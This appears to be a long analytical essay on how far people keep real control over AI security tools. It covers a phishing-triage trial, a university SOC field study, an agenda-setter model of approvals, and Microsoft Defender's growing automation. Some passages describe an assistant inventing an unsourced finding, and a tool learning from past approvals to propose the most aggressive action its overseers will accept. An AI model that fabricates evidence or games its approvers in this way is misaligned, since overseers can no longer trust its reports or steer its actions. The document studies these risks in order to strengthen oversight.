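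### Microsoft's phishing trial

The best evidence on security analysts comes from a Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested the company's AI agent for sorting suspicious emails that employees report. Bono randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdicts and could read its reasons, with the emails it called malicious listed first. The 59 in the "blind" group got the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it.

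The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 email the agent's reasoning about a genuine one. Each queue contained one attack wrongly marked "not malicious" and one harmless email wrongly marked "malicious". Bono told the aware group that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the queue.

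| Agent's verdict | The email was in fact | Analysts wrong, with the verdict | Analysts wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not malicious | An attack (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | An attack | 12% | 18% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack nearly three times as often as those who saw no verdict. A correct "not malicious" verdict cut false alarms by more than half. Analysts' discrimination, the share of bad verdicts they rejected minus the share of good verdicts they rejected, fell only from 0.48 to 0.40. The verdict mainly made them less willing to call any email malicious, and only slightly worse at telling attacks from harmless emails. A sensible person who learned that 19 out of 20 such emails are harmless would react in roughly the same way.

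The wrong "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference to how often analysts made mistakes. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp these verdicts, and points out that the aware group spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group did. But each analyst saw only one planted error of this kind. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 24 points more, so a fair number of analysts could still have accepted the wrong verdicts without checking them.

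### Closing emails that nobody has read

Microsoft's product already closes the emails that the agent judges not malicious, so analysts never see them. Bono recommends keeping this policy. He argues that analysts who see these emails mostly agree with the agent, so their review takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

The times in the trial support him. His table labels them as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes. Analysts spent about 37 minutes reading the 20 emails marked "not malicious" and caught the planted attack 54% of the time, or one attack for a little over an hour of reading. They spent about 13 minutes on the five emails marked "malicious" and found 3.5 attacks on average, or one every four minutes. With the agent making no errors, analysts who read only the "malicious" pile found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. With the planted errors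 and the higher rate of attacks in the experiment, they found 3.1 times as many.

But under the policy, analysts would give up even their weak review of everything outside the "malicious" pile. By the rates in the table, they would catch about 81% of attacks if they read everything with the agent's verdicts, compared with 70% if they read only that pile. Bono says the productivity gains do not reduce protection, because the 70% was not significantly below the control group's 79%. After he adjusted for experience, the estimated loss was four percentage points. He had suggested three points as a tolerable difference in his research question, and a trial of this size can easily miss a real loss of four.

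The control group caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly cleared, so the same data could justify hiding the verdict from analysts instead of hiding the email. The blind group might have shown how well hiding the verdict works, but Bono's published comparison of these errors covers only the other two groups.

Once nobody reads the closed emails, the team also stops learning how many attacks are among them. The agent caught all 11 malicious emails, but this is weak evidence that it rarely misses attacks, since a tool that misses 24% of them has about a 1 in 20 chance of catching 11 in a row. A team could keep measuring by having analysts read a random sample of closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict. If one closed email in 20 were an attack, as in the experiment, a daily sample of 20 would usually include at least one.

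Closed alerts may also be the least investigated. Four of the five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one.

### When deference pays

By Bono's rates, 19 of every 20 "not malicious" verdicts are right. Seeing the verdict prevents about 4 false alarms across those 19 (19 × 0.21) and adds an average of 0.29 missed attacks on the wrong one. The aware group was therefore wrong to defer if a missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms (4 / 0.29).

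If a share p of these verdicts is right, the break-even cost of a missed attack, counted in false alarms, is

0.21p / (0.29(1 − p))

At 99% it is about 72. This assumes the 0.21 and 0.29 stay the same when the tool improves, although analysts would probably defer more to a better tool.

Suppose a false alarm wastes 15 minutes of a colleague's time. Deferring to the machine is then worthwhile at 95% accuracy if the average missed attack creates less than about three and a half hours of work, and at 99% if it creates less than about 18 hours. Most missed phishing emails create no work, because nobody clicks on them. But if one in 1,000 leads to a breach that takes 10,000 hours to repair, the average is ten hours, so deferring is worthwhile at 99% accuracy but not at 95%.

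The trial also rewarded analysts for following the machine's verdict. They earned four points for catching an attack and one for clearing a harmless email, and Bono based their pay on both speed and score. Under this scoring, following the verdict gained them an average of 2.8 points per 20 emails, so their 46% miss rate is weak evidence of irrational bias. A company that loses more from one missed attack than from 14 false alarms would still want its analysts to behave differently.

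A determined attacker can make these calculations wrong. The 95% is an average over ordinary email, and an attacker who finds a message that the agent passes will send more like it.

### Mistakes that the tool and the reviewer share

A second check adds most protection when it fails in different cases from the first. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors divided by the rate on independently planted ones, measures how far that is true. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently. Ghanem derives it from an older result about software:

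P(an error gets past both) = average(b) × average(t) + Cov(b, t)

For each case, b is the probability that the machine makes an error and t is the probability that the reviewer misses it. Their covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the reviewer.

Suppose half of all phishing emails are crude and half are polished. The tool misses 1% of the crude ones and 19% of the polished ones, for an average of 10%. The reviewer, who doesn't see the tool's verdict, misses 10% and 50%, for an average of 30%. If their errors were independent, 3% of phishing emails would get past both. Instead 4.8% do, because both miss polished emails more often. The reviewer misses 48% of the emails the tool misses, which is 1.6 times the reviewer's 30% miss rate for all phishing emails. If seeing the tool's "not malicious" verdict raised that 48% to 70%, the ratio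 would rise to 2.3.

Dividing Bono's 46% by 17% gives 2.7, which measures only the effect of seeing the verdict. Both percentages come from the same set of planted errors, with the verdict shown to one group and not the other, so any difficulty that the agent and the analysts share cancels out. Ghanem's ratio is a different measure because it would also include that shared difficulty, and computing it would require the agent's real mistakes. Bono's planted errors used attacks that the agent had recognised. Emails that fool the agent may be harder for people too, who would then miss more than 46% of them.

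Ghanem predicts a higher ratio when reviewers see the verdict before recording their own judgement than when they see it afterwards. Nobody has tested this directly. Bono's trial supports it only indirectly, because the control group never saw a verdict.

### What practitioners worry about

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations. Participants rated five risks of using language models, including invented facts and data leaks, and over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview. The researchers supplied the list, so the ratings don't show whether participants would have raised over-reliance unprompted. But a few admitted they don't always check a model's output.

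One SOC manager described how colleagues come to trust a tool once they see it work, until "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They skip it again, and the model ends up making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The manager was describing a fear, not a measured trend. Participants also blamed inexperience, exhaustion and time pressure, and thought analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with a machine.

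A majority wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This fits Bono's results, because it shifts the tool's errors into the cases it flags, which analysts still check carefully. It also makes those flags more numerous and less reliable, which adds to alert fatigue.

### The 3CX warnings

In March 2023, attackers inserted malicious code into the desktop phone app of 3CX, a company with more than 600,000 customers. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* reports that the infected versions carried a valid digital signature, so they appeared to be genuine 3CX software. On 22 March, security products, including one from SentinelOne, began to flag the app. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) reports that 3CX's support team knew about the warnings for a week before the company acted.

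Many customers also took the warnings for false positives. Fortinet reports that many organisations told their security software to ignore the app. SentinelOne's product had been blocking it automatically, so customers who made exceptions in that product turned off a defence that was working. Huntress found that the malicious code waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers. Someone who dismissed the warning therefore saw nothing go wrong and had no reason to reconsider.

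This was in some ways the opposite of automation bias. But 3CX dismissed the warnings partly because another tool had found the app clean. According to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), chief executive Nick Galea said his team had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. He said VirusTotal "gave our app the all clear" and that the team got the same result a few days later. The warnings had come from the app's behaviour while it was running, which a clean scan of the file could not explain.

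Galea said false positives were not unusual for phone apps like this one, so his first guess was reasonable. But the second scan added little because it repeated the check that had already passed. With so many customers at risk, it would have been worth investigating what the app was doing. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the case to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts.

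Analysts are sometimes right to overrule a tool. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a university SOC where analysts closed seven tickets that an AI assistant had labelled malicious, and at least one of the assistant's verdicts was clearly wrong.

### Judging first and giving reasons

One remedy is to make reviewers record a judgement before they see the verdict. Psychologists call measures like this cognitive forcing functions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in single decisions, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among participants who enjoyed effortful thinking less.

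Judging before seeing the tool's verdict also doesn't help when the reviewer and the tool make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes "false confirmation" among pathologists, in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate reinforced it. An analyst who wrongly judges an email safe and then sees the tool's "not malicious" verdict will probably close the case with more confidence.

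Having analysts judge first also creates more work. If they do as well as Bono's control group, they will disagree with about 7.5 of every 20 "not malicious" verdicts. Only about one in nine of these disagreements will involve a real attack, or about one in 43 if the tool is right 99% of the time. Someone must then settle each disagreement, and a busy team will be tempted to settle them all in the tool's favour. Judging first therefore makes most sense for actions where a mistake would be very damaging, or for a random sample of routine cases.

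Ghanem recommends tracking how often reviewers record a judgement before seeing the machine's verdict, and how often they then disagree with it. If a tool is known to make mistakes and reviewers never disagree with it, the recorded judgements are probably a formality.

Another remedy is to ask reviewers why they agree. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. The most effective versions were also the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. In a SOC, requiring a reason would at least make agreeing as much work as disagreeing. But an analyst can copy the tool's explanation, so the form should ask for a fact that the explanation doesn't contain, such as whether colleagues of the supposed sender confirm that this person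 sent the email.

Having the tool explain more is a less promising remedy. In five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Some of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed had noticed the problem, and one pointed out that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer.

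AI reviewers also need independence. Tsegai and colleagues tested a design in which a model reviewed its own decision while seeing its earlier reasoning. The model corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones. Their own design keeps the challenge separate from the original investigation, and its judging agent corrected 31 wrong decisions without making any right ones wrong.

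### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law now mentions automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the rule as amended in July 2026, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

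Automation bias resists training, and awareness does little to reduce it. Bono's aware group knew that one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong, yet still missed nearly half of the attacks that had received that verdict. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the rule for focusing on providers, because the system's design and the conditions in which it is used both contribute to the bias. Even the best warning label can fail if an employer gives an analyst 1.4 minutes per alert.

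The rule doesn't apply yet. Leaseurope reports that the EU postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards.

Many defensive services will probably remain outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. AI that acts as a safety component of critical infrastructure counts as high-risk, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission gives cybersecurity monitoring of energy grid networks as an example of a system that is out of scope.

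Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A SOC could adopt this rule voluntarily for its most serious decisions. If two analysts each independently missed 17% of the tool's wrong verdicts, about 3% would get past both. If both had read the verdict first and each missed 46%, at least 21% would get past both, and more if the verdict misled them in the same cases.

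## Who assembles the evidence and who proposes the action

Two careful analysts who judge a case separately can still both get it wrong if they work from the same incomplete account. They can also approve an action neither would have chosen, because nobody offered them a better option. Giving analysts more time and having them trust the AI tool less doesn't solve either problem.

Suppose a tool reports that a retailer's web server is infected and proposes to isolate it, but has overlooked a maintenance record showing that a contractor installed the suspicious program that morning. The analyst checks every statement in the report, finds them all accurate, and approves. The analyst has lost direction through integration, which is the work of combining scattered evidence into one account of what is happening. An analyst loses direction this way when the account omits or distorts something that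 would have changed the decision, and the analyst has no practical way to notice.

Suppose the server really is infected and the report is complete. The analyst would prefer to block the one outside address the intruder is using and keep the shop open, but the screen offers only "isolate" and "reject". Rejecting would leave the intruder free, so the analyst approves. The analyst has lost direction by losing the initiative, which is the choice of what to look at, when to act and which options to put forward. Direction is lost this way when the approver would have chosen a feasible action that nobody proposed.

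An investigator can separate problems of integration from problems of initiative by changing one thing at a time. The problem was integration if the analyst decides differently after seeing the underlying records, and initiative if the analyst decides differently when given a third option. (In Aghion and Tirole's model the two go together, because a subordinate who learns what the projects are worth also proposes one.) A discrimination score can detect a loss of integration if the planted cases include misleading reports. It can't detect a loss of initiative, because the analyst was right to approve isolating the server, which was better than doing nothing.

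### Uncertainty absorption

Organisations had the first problem long before they had AI. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions. Recipients can't easily check the reasoning, so they mostly have to trust the source. Whoever is closest to the evidence therefore gains influence over the decision without any formal authority.

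Suppose a tool finds a 70% chance that a thief has a manager's password and, if the thief has it, a 70% chance that the thief has opened the customer database. The chance that both are true is 49%. If the tool reports both conclusions as findings, without the probabilities, the analyst reads that a thief has opened the database. A company that wants to take the database offline only when the chance of a break-in there is above 60% would then do so by mistake.

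An executive who has to decide whether to close the shop can't read the logs and has to rely on a summary, which inevitably leaves out some of the doubt in the evidence. How much doubt it conveys is important, and depends partly on presentation. Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, compared two urban planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, an AI simulation that predicts the effects of planning policies 20 years ahead. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026), the software presented highly speculative scenarios with the same polish as its more reliable predictions.

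Ocean's planners showed the public detailed 3D scenarios and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences mistook the scenarios for reality and no longer saw a need for planners to interpret them. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, limited the detail and treated the software as one aid among several. Their audiences distinguished the forecasts from reality and still relied on the planners.

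The two sites may have differed in other ways, and planners can keep their authority while making poor forecasts. Mountain's planners also limited the public's part in the modelling, so the public still depended on evidence that others had selected. But at Mountain, people selected that evidence and could say how much to trust their selection.

Leonardi and Leavell also discuss transport nurses, who help arrange the transfer of critically ill children to specialist hospitals. The nurse gathers measurements and observations and condenses them into a short numerical summary, but does not make the diagnosis or decide on the transfer. Doctors may accept a transfer too early if the summary sounds too certain, or delay lifesaving care if it sounds too doubtful. A tool that drafts incident reports for an SOC serves much the same function.

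### A field study in a university SOC

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months. They spent much of each shift copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into the next and waiting. None of the systems was connected to the others, so "the analyst was the integration layer". They spent only a small part of their time deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion.

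They built an AI assistant, the Companion, to do the copying. It checks the reputation of an outside address, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, finds which device was using that internal address, and looks up the device's owner. Each search depends on the result of the one before. The Companion then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can only read data, so a faulty investigation wastes time but changes nothing on the network.

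Between late April and the end of July 2026, six analysts used the Companion on 108 real tickets. The researchers compared each draft with the report that the analyst finally filed:

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |
| Recommended action | 74 (69%) |

On the other 34 tickets, the analysts deleted the recommended action and filed a report recommending none. They usually changed little else. The final report's wording had a median similarity of 94% to the draft on those tickets, compared with 97% on the others. A report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it still named the same machines and addresses. So the analysts mostly accepted the Companion's investigation but decided for themselves what it meant.

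The analysts often had information that the Companion lacked. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those involved Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Intruders use these tunnels to control infected machines, but students also set them up for their own projects. The analysts knew how common student tunnels were on their campus, and the Companion had no tool for checking this.

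Suppose 500 students and one intruder run tunnels on a network. An alert about a tunnel has a 1 in 501 chance of being about the intruder. At a bank where one employee and one intruder run tunnels, the chance is one in two, although the alert looks the same. The analysts were reasonable to overrule the Companion, although its doubt was also reasonable given the information it had.

The analysts also gathered some of the evidence themselves. They added their own screenshots to 51 reports, and on 12 tickets they supplied details about a device, a user or the network traffic that the Companion had failed to find. Once, the Companion listed a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst didn't discover it was invented until they asked where it had come from.

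However, on 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent the Companion no message after the opening request. In the whole study, analysts pointed out a skipped step on four tickets and asked for a wider search on two. Analysts therefore usually left the Companion to decide where to look next, and judged what it brought back.

In the first four weeks, analysts used the Companion on only three tickets, because it reported its search results as text, which they couldn't trust without repeating the searches. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on 48% of all tickets. A screenshot reverses some of the uncertainty absorption, because the analyst gets the evidence along with the conclusion. But it shows only a page that the tool opened, so it wouldn't have revealed the overlooked maintenance record in the web-server example.

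### What the study can't settle

Analysts changed the Companion's verdict on 36 tickets, making it milder on 34 and more severe on two. They accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts, and they never added an action or proposed a stronger one than the Companion had.

One possible innocent explanation for this pattern is that the Companion was so cautious that it recommended every action anybody could reasonably want, leaving the analysts nothing to add. Or the analysts may have treated its recommendation as the most that could be necessary and only asked whether to do less. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. If one of the 38 tickets judged benign was a real attack, both the Companion and the analyst missed it. Bono's phishing trial could measure such misses because he had planted them.

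On each of the 26 tickets that the Companion called uncertain and the analysts closed as benign, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement of doubt before filing the report. By March and Simon's definition, the analyst, rather than the Companion, absorbed the uncertainty. This does little harm for an ordinary student tunnel. But a manager who later reads the reports to find out how often the SOC is unsure about tunnels will find 15 plain "benign" verdicts.

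The analysts also directed the Companion more than the low number of messages suggests. They could write their own standing instructions for it, covering the order of searches, when to abandon a line of inquiry, and the layout of the report. On the 55 tickets where the Companion used instructions written by an analyst, the median similarity between draft and final report was 98%, compared with 70% on the 38 tickets that used the original instructions. Some of the reuse that looks like deference may therefore come from analysts who had already told the tool how to investigate. In the terms of the intervention test, they directed it in policy time rather than incident time. But the analysts chose which instructions to use on each ticket, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference in similarity.

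Other conditions also favoured human judgement. Analysts used the Companion voluntarily, so they could avoid it on cases they thought it would handle badly. Managers gave access only to experienced analysts, all with at least six months in the job. The tool had no official status, which the researchers think made people more careful. The researchers who built it were also on hand to answer questions. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. New staff whose manager expects them to use such a tool on every alert may well overrule it less often.

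An SOC could measure what it loses by letting an AI tool assemble the evidence. It would select 100 past incidents, each with one record that decides the case, and leave that record out of the tool's report. One group of analysts would work from the report, with access to all the usual systems, and another would investigate by hand. If the first group finds the missing record in 20 cases and the second in 70, then relying on the report led analysts to miss it in 50 more cases. The second group is necessary because people who investigate by hand also overlook things.

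### The agenda-setter model

The university analysts could write whatever they liked in their reports, but many approval screens allow only a yes or a no. An approver limited to those two choices can end up far from the outcome they prefer, even with perfect information. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) explain why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, which looks at local referendums where an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and the residents vote on it. The official wants to spend as much as possible. If the residents vote no, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law. Nobody else can propose a budget, so residents who want a moderate one can't get it by voting no.

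The same reasoning applies to a scale of containment from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (shutting down the whole network). The approver wants 4, perhaps isolating the infected servers and leaving everything else running. Engineers have tuned the tool to 9. If the approver rejects the tool's proposal, nothing happens, so the fallback is 0.

If the approver dislikes an outcome in proportion to its distance from 4, they will accept any proposal that is no further from 4 than the fallback. The fallback is 4 steps away, so they will accept anything up to 8. A tool with this information proposes 8, the acceptable level closest to its target, and the proposal passes. (At exactly 8 the approver is indifferent, which Romer and Rosenthal count as a yes.) The approver ends up no better off than with no response at all, despite understanding everything and making no mistake.

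More generally, call the approver's preferred level a, the fallback s and the tool's target t. When s is below a and t is above it, the outcome is

min(t, 2a − s)

A worse fallback therefore gives the proposer more power. In Oregon, the fallback for a school district was based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts that had spent little in 1916 would end up with larger budgets than similar districts that had spent more. Residents of the low-spending districts would approve a high budget because the alternative was almost no money for schools.

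In an SOC, the attacker partly determines how bad the fallback is. Suppose ransomware is spreading, and doing nothing is now as bad for the approver as an outcome 6 steps from the preferred one. The approver will accept anything up to 10, including the tool's 9. A fast-moving attack leaves less time to think and makes rejecting a proposal more harmful, so even an approver who thinks very fast loses influence in an emergency.

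A better fallback has the opposite effect. If the company lets the tool carry out a level 3 response without asking, such as temporarily blocking a few addresses, a rejection leaves the response at 3 instead of 0. The approver now refuses anything above 5, so the tool proposes 5. Romer and Rosenthal found the same "seemingly perverse" result for taxes, where most voters may be better off if the official can impose a small tax without their approval. This is a reason besides speed to use Ghanem's action envelope, since letting the tool take small actions alone makes it easier for people to refuse large ones.

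The model also shows that counting changed outcomes is not enough for the intervention test. If the approver's preferred level falls from 4 to 3, the outcome falls from 8 to 6. If an engineer raises the tool's target from 9 to 10, the outcome stays at 8. An investigator who made only these two changes would conclude that the approver directs the response. But if the engineer had set the target anywhere between 0 and 8, the outcome would have matched it. The approver's preferences determine the range of possible outcomes, and the tool's target determines the outcome within that range. The investigator should therefore also record how far each outcome is from what the people wanted.

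### Tools without a strategy

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer knows what voters will accept. Most defensive tools probably propose a fixed default instead, such as a standard response for each type of alert, whether or not the approver is likely to agree. If a tool always proposed 9, an approver who wants 4 would reject it, since 9 is 5 steps away and the approver would rather have nothing.

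A more moderate default still affects the outcome. The table compares a strategic tool tuned to 9 with one that always proposes 7, for three incidents in which the approver wants different levels of containment and the fallback is 0:

| Level the approver wants | Strategic tool tuned to 9 | Tool that always proposes 7 | Approver can amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 (rejected) | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
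| 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

In these cases, the fixed default is never worse for the approver than the strategic tool, and in two of them it is better. But it produces the same response to the second and third incidents even though the approver wanted different ones, because the screen shows only one option. Nobody designed this tool to exploit the approver, and whoever chose its default years ago may not have thought about approvals at all.

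Training could turn a fixed default into something like a strategy. Suppose a developer rewards a tool for containing attacks and for getting its proposals approved. If proposals at 9 are rejected and proposals at 8 are approved, the tool learns to propose 8, even though nobody intended it to. It learns from past approvals which proposals will pass, which Romer and Rosenthal assume their official already knows.

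Uncertainty about what the approver will accept weakens this effect. Suppose the highest containment level an analyst will accept varies evenly between 6 and 10, and the tool's score is the level it proposes if the analyst approves and zero otherwise. A proposal of 8 passes half the time and scores 4 on average, while a proposal of 6 always passes and scores 6, the highest average possible. A tool that learns each analyst's limit separately could score higher with most of them.

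Experiments suggest that control of the agenda matters outside the theory too. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) found that controlling the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but left open how broad those circumstances are. The finding may not carry over fully to an SOC, because an agenda has more room to influence a committee whose members want different things than it has to influence a single analyst.

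### Amendments and menus

If the analyst can easily change the proposal, the outcome is 4, whatever the tool proposes. Suppose instead that working out an alternative and entering it takes enough effort to be as bad for the analyst as being 2 steps from the preferred level. The analyst will then accept anything up to 6, and a strategic tool will propose 6. Each extra step's worth of effort gives the tool one more step of containment, until the effort is worth 4 steps. Above that, amending is no better than rejecting, and the outcome is 8 again.

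An "edit" button that opens an empty form may therefore be of little use at three in the morning, and much less useful than a slider that already shows which machines each level would isolate.

In the model, how well Drexler's recommended menu of options works depends on how the options are spread. Suppose the approver prefers level 4. If the tool offers 2, 5 and 8, the approver picks 5, which is one step away. If it offers 7, 8 and 9, the approver picks 7, which is three steps away. Between 4 and 9, less containment keeps more of the business running and more containment stops more of the attack, so Drexler's rule for discarding options gives the tool no reason to leave out 4. But a short menu can't include every level, and the rule doesn't determine which of the remaining levels to omit.

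Requiring the tool to offer options across the whole range would limit the damage. If it must offer 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the approver is never more than one step from the preferred level, whatever target the engineers have given the tool. Real incidents involve different kinds of action, such as isolating a server or suspending an account, so a full set of options can quickly become too long to read. An SOC could still require at least one milder and one stronger alternative to every serious proposal. This would also have made the university study more informative, because the analysts would have had a stronger action to accept or refuse.

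Romer and Rosenthal model a single vote, whereas an SOC uses the same tool every day. Analysts who keep accepting 8 when they want 4 can complain, and an engineer can change the target to 4 so that the tool's proposals no longer need amending. This remedy works only if the analysts notice the problem. They can see when the tool proposes more than they want, but they can't easily see when its description of the attack has led them to want more than they should.

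Suppose three servers are infected but the tool reports six, because it also counted machines that had only received a harmless scan. An approver who would have wanted 4 now wants 6. If the approver can amend the proposal freely or choose from a full menu, they choose 6 and believe it is the right amount. To find the mistake, somebody has to count the infected servers without using the tool's report.

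## Whether a bounded service stays bounded once people depend on it

A team that has relied on a tool's reports for three years may have nobody left who can count infected servers by hand. The team then depends on the tool, meaning that it can no longer do the work acceptably without the tool. Drexler's scheme needs services that stay bounded, but dependence gives people reasons to loosen the bounds. When a bound stops a tool from doing something useful, somebody must do that work another way or let the tool do it.

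### Five bounds that can loosen

Suppose a retailer buys a tool to mark alerts "escalate" or "close". The analysts like its notes, so they ask it to summarise incidents, then to recommend responses, then to draft the reports that managers read. Each request is small. An auditor can compare last month's output with the original task description to see how far the task has grown, and ask who approved each addition.

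A tool's permissions tend to expand to fit its task. The tool begins with read-only access, like the university's Companion, and gets permission to isolate machines after a night when no analyst was awake to do it. A year later the company has given up its night shift, so it can't easily revoke that permission. An auditor should list every permission the tool holds, who granted it, and whether the reason still applies. The list has to include indirect permissions, because a tool that can edit the rules of another tool that isolates machines has much the same power as one that can isolate them itself.

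Limits on resources usually loosen in emergencies. For example, a manager might raise the cap on isolations from 20 an hour to 100 during a bad week, and nobody lowers it afterwards. Overseers can check for this by comparing the current cap with the approved one and working out how much damage the tool could do before reaching the current cap.

A defensive service is harder to limit in time than a translation service, because the work never ends. Individual actions can still have time limits. A block on an outside address might last a day, but if an intruder once returned an hour after a block expired, staff may set all blocks to renew automatically. An auditor can count the blocks, exceptions and access rights still in place after their intended term.

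A company can lose some of its practical power to switch the tool off even though the switch still works. Suppose three analysts on duty can check 288 alerts a day by hand, and the company cuts the shift to one because the tool does the rest. If it then switches the tool off, it can check only 96 alerts a day. To measure this loss, the team has to work without the tool for a while and count the planted attacks it catches, because testing the switch in a laboratory won't reveal the problem.

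### Wider scope, difficult removal and independent aims

A tool can gain scope, become hard to remove, or acquire aims of its own, but the first two don't imply the third. An engineer who copies a firewall rule from one office to 400 has greatly increased its scope, but the rule still blocks the same connections whatever the consequences. Likewise, a hospital's power supply has no aims, even though the hospital can't do without it.

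Wider scope lets a tool affect more things, and dependence makes the tool more disruptive to stop. Neither changes how the tool selects its actions, which determines whether it is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. Conversely, a research agent in a sealed test environment might pursue a goal persistently with almost no permissions and nobody relying on it.

The three outcomes also need different remedies. A company can narrow a tool's scope by withdrawing permissions, and make the tool easier to remove by keeping staff who can do the work. Neither step would remove any aims the tool already had. But wide scope and heavy dependence would make such aims more dangerous, because the tool could do more and people would hesitate longer before stopping it.

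### How Microsoft Defender came to act by default

Microsoft's security product, Defender, is a good case for tracing scope because Microsoft has documented many of the changes. When Microsoft introduced automated investigation in the version for large organisations, the default setting required a person to approve any remediation, such as removing a malicious file. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* shows that customers who joined from 16 August 2020 got full automation by default. In January 2021, Microsoft announced in a blog post, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), that existing customers who had opted into previews would move to full automation the next month. Those customers could change the setting back, and any automation levels they had already set for groups of machines did not change.

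The post gave delay as the main reason, since malware could spread while an action waited for approval. Customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than other customers. But customers chose their own settings, so those with full automation may have differed in other ways, and the count of removals doesn't show how many were mistakes.

Under the older default, a proposed action lapses after seven days without approval, as if someone had rejected it. Part of the 40% may therefore come from proposals that nobody opened. Companies that left the queue unread had a person in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but they gave up very little real control when the machine began acting without approval.

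Since then Microsoft has widened the range of actions Defender can take, as well as its authority to take them. Defender began to contain compromised user accounts across a customer's machines, which Microsoft calls an "on-by-default capability". In November 2025 Microsoft introduced predictive shielding, in which Defender contains a machine, predicts where the attacker will go next, and hardens the likely targets. A preview in May 2026 added automatic isolation of a hacked machine. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, the earlier automatic method worked through neighbouring machines, while the new one cuts off the hacked machine directly.

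In November 2026, Microsoft's *defender news* blog announced the latest step, vulnerability shielding, which restricts access to machines with a known flaw until someone installs the patch. During an attack, Defender applies these shields without human approval, and the feature is on by default. Before an attack, Defender simulates a shield's effect against 90 days of real activity and then proposes it, but a person must approve it. Administrators can exclude machines, undo a shield with one click, or turn the feature off.

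This split between emergencies and preparation is close to what Ghanem recommends for fast, reversible actions, but the scope is far wider than in 2020. A tool that once needed approval to remove a file now restricts machines that no attacker has reached. Microsoft reports that Defender disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month with over 99% confidence. If that means up to one judgement in 100 is wrong, as many as 680 disruptions a month across all customers could be mistaken, each interrupting somebody's work even though it may be easy to undo.

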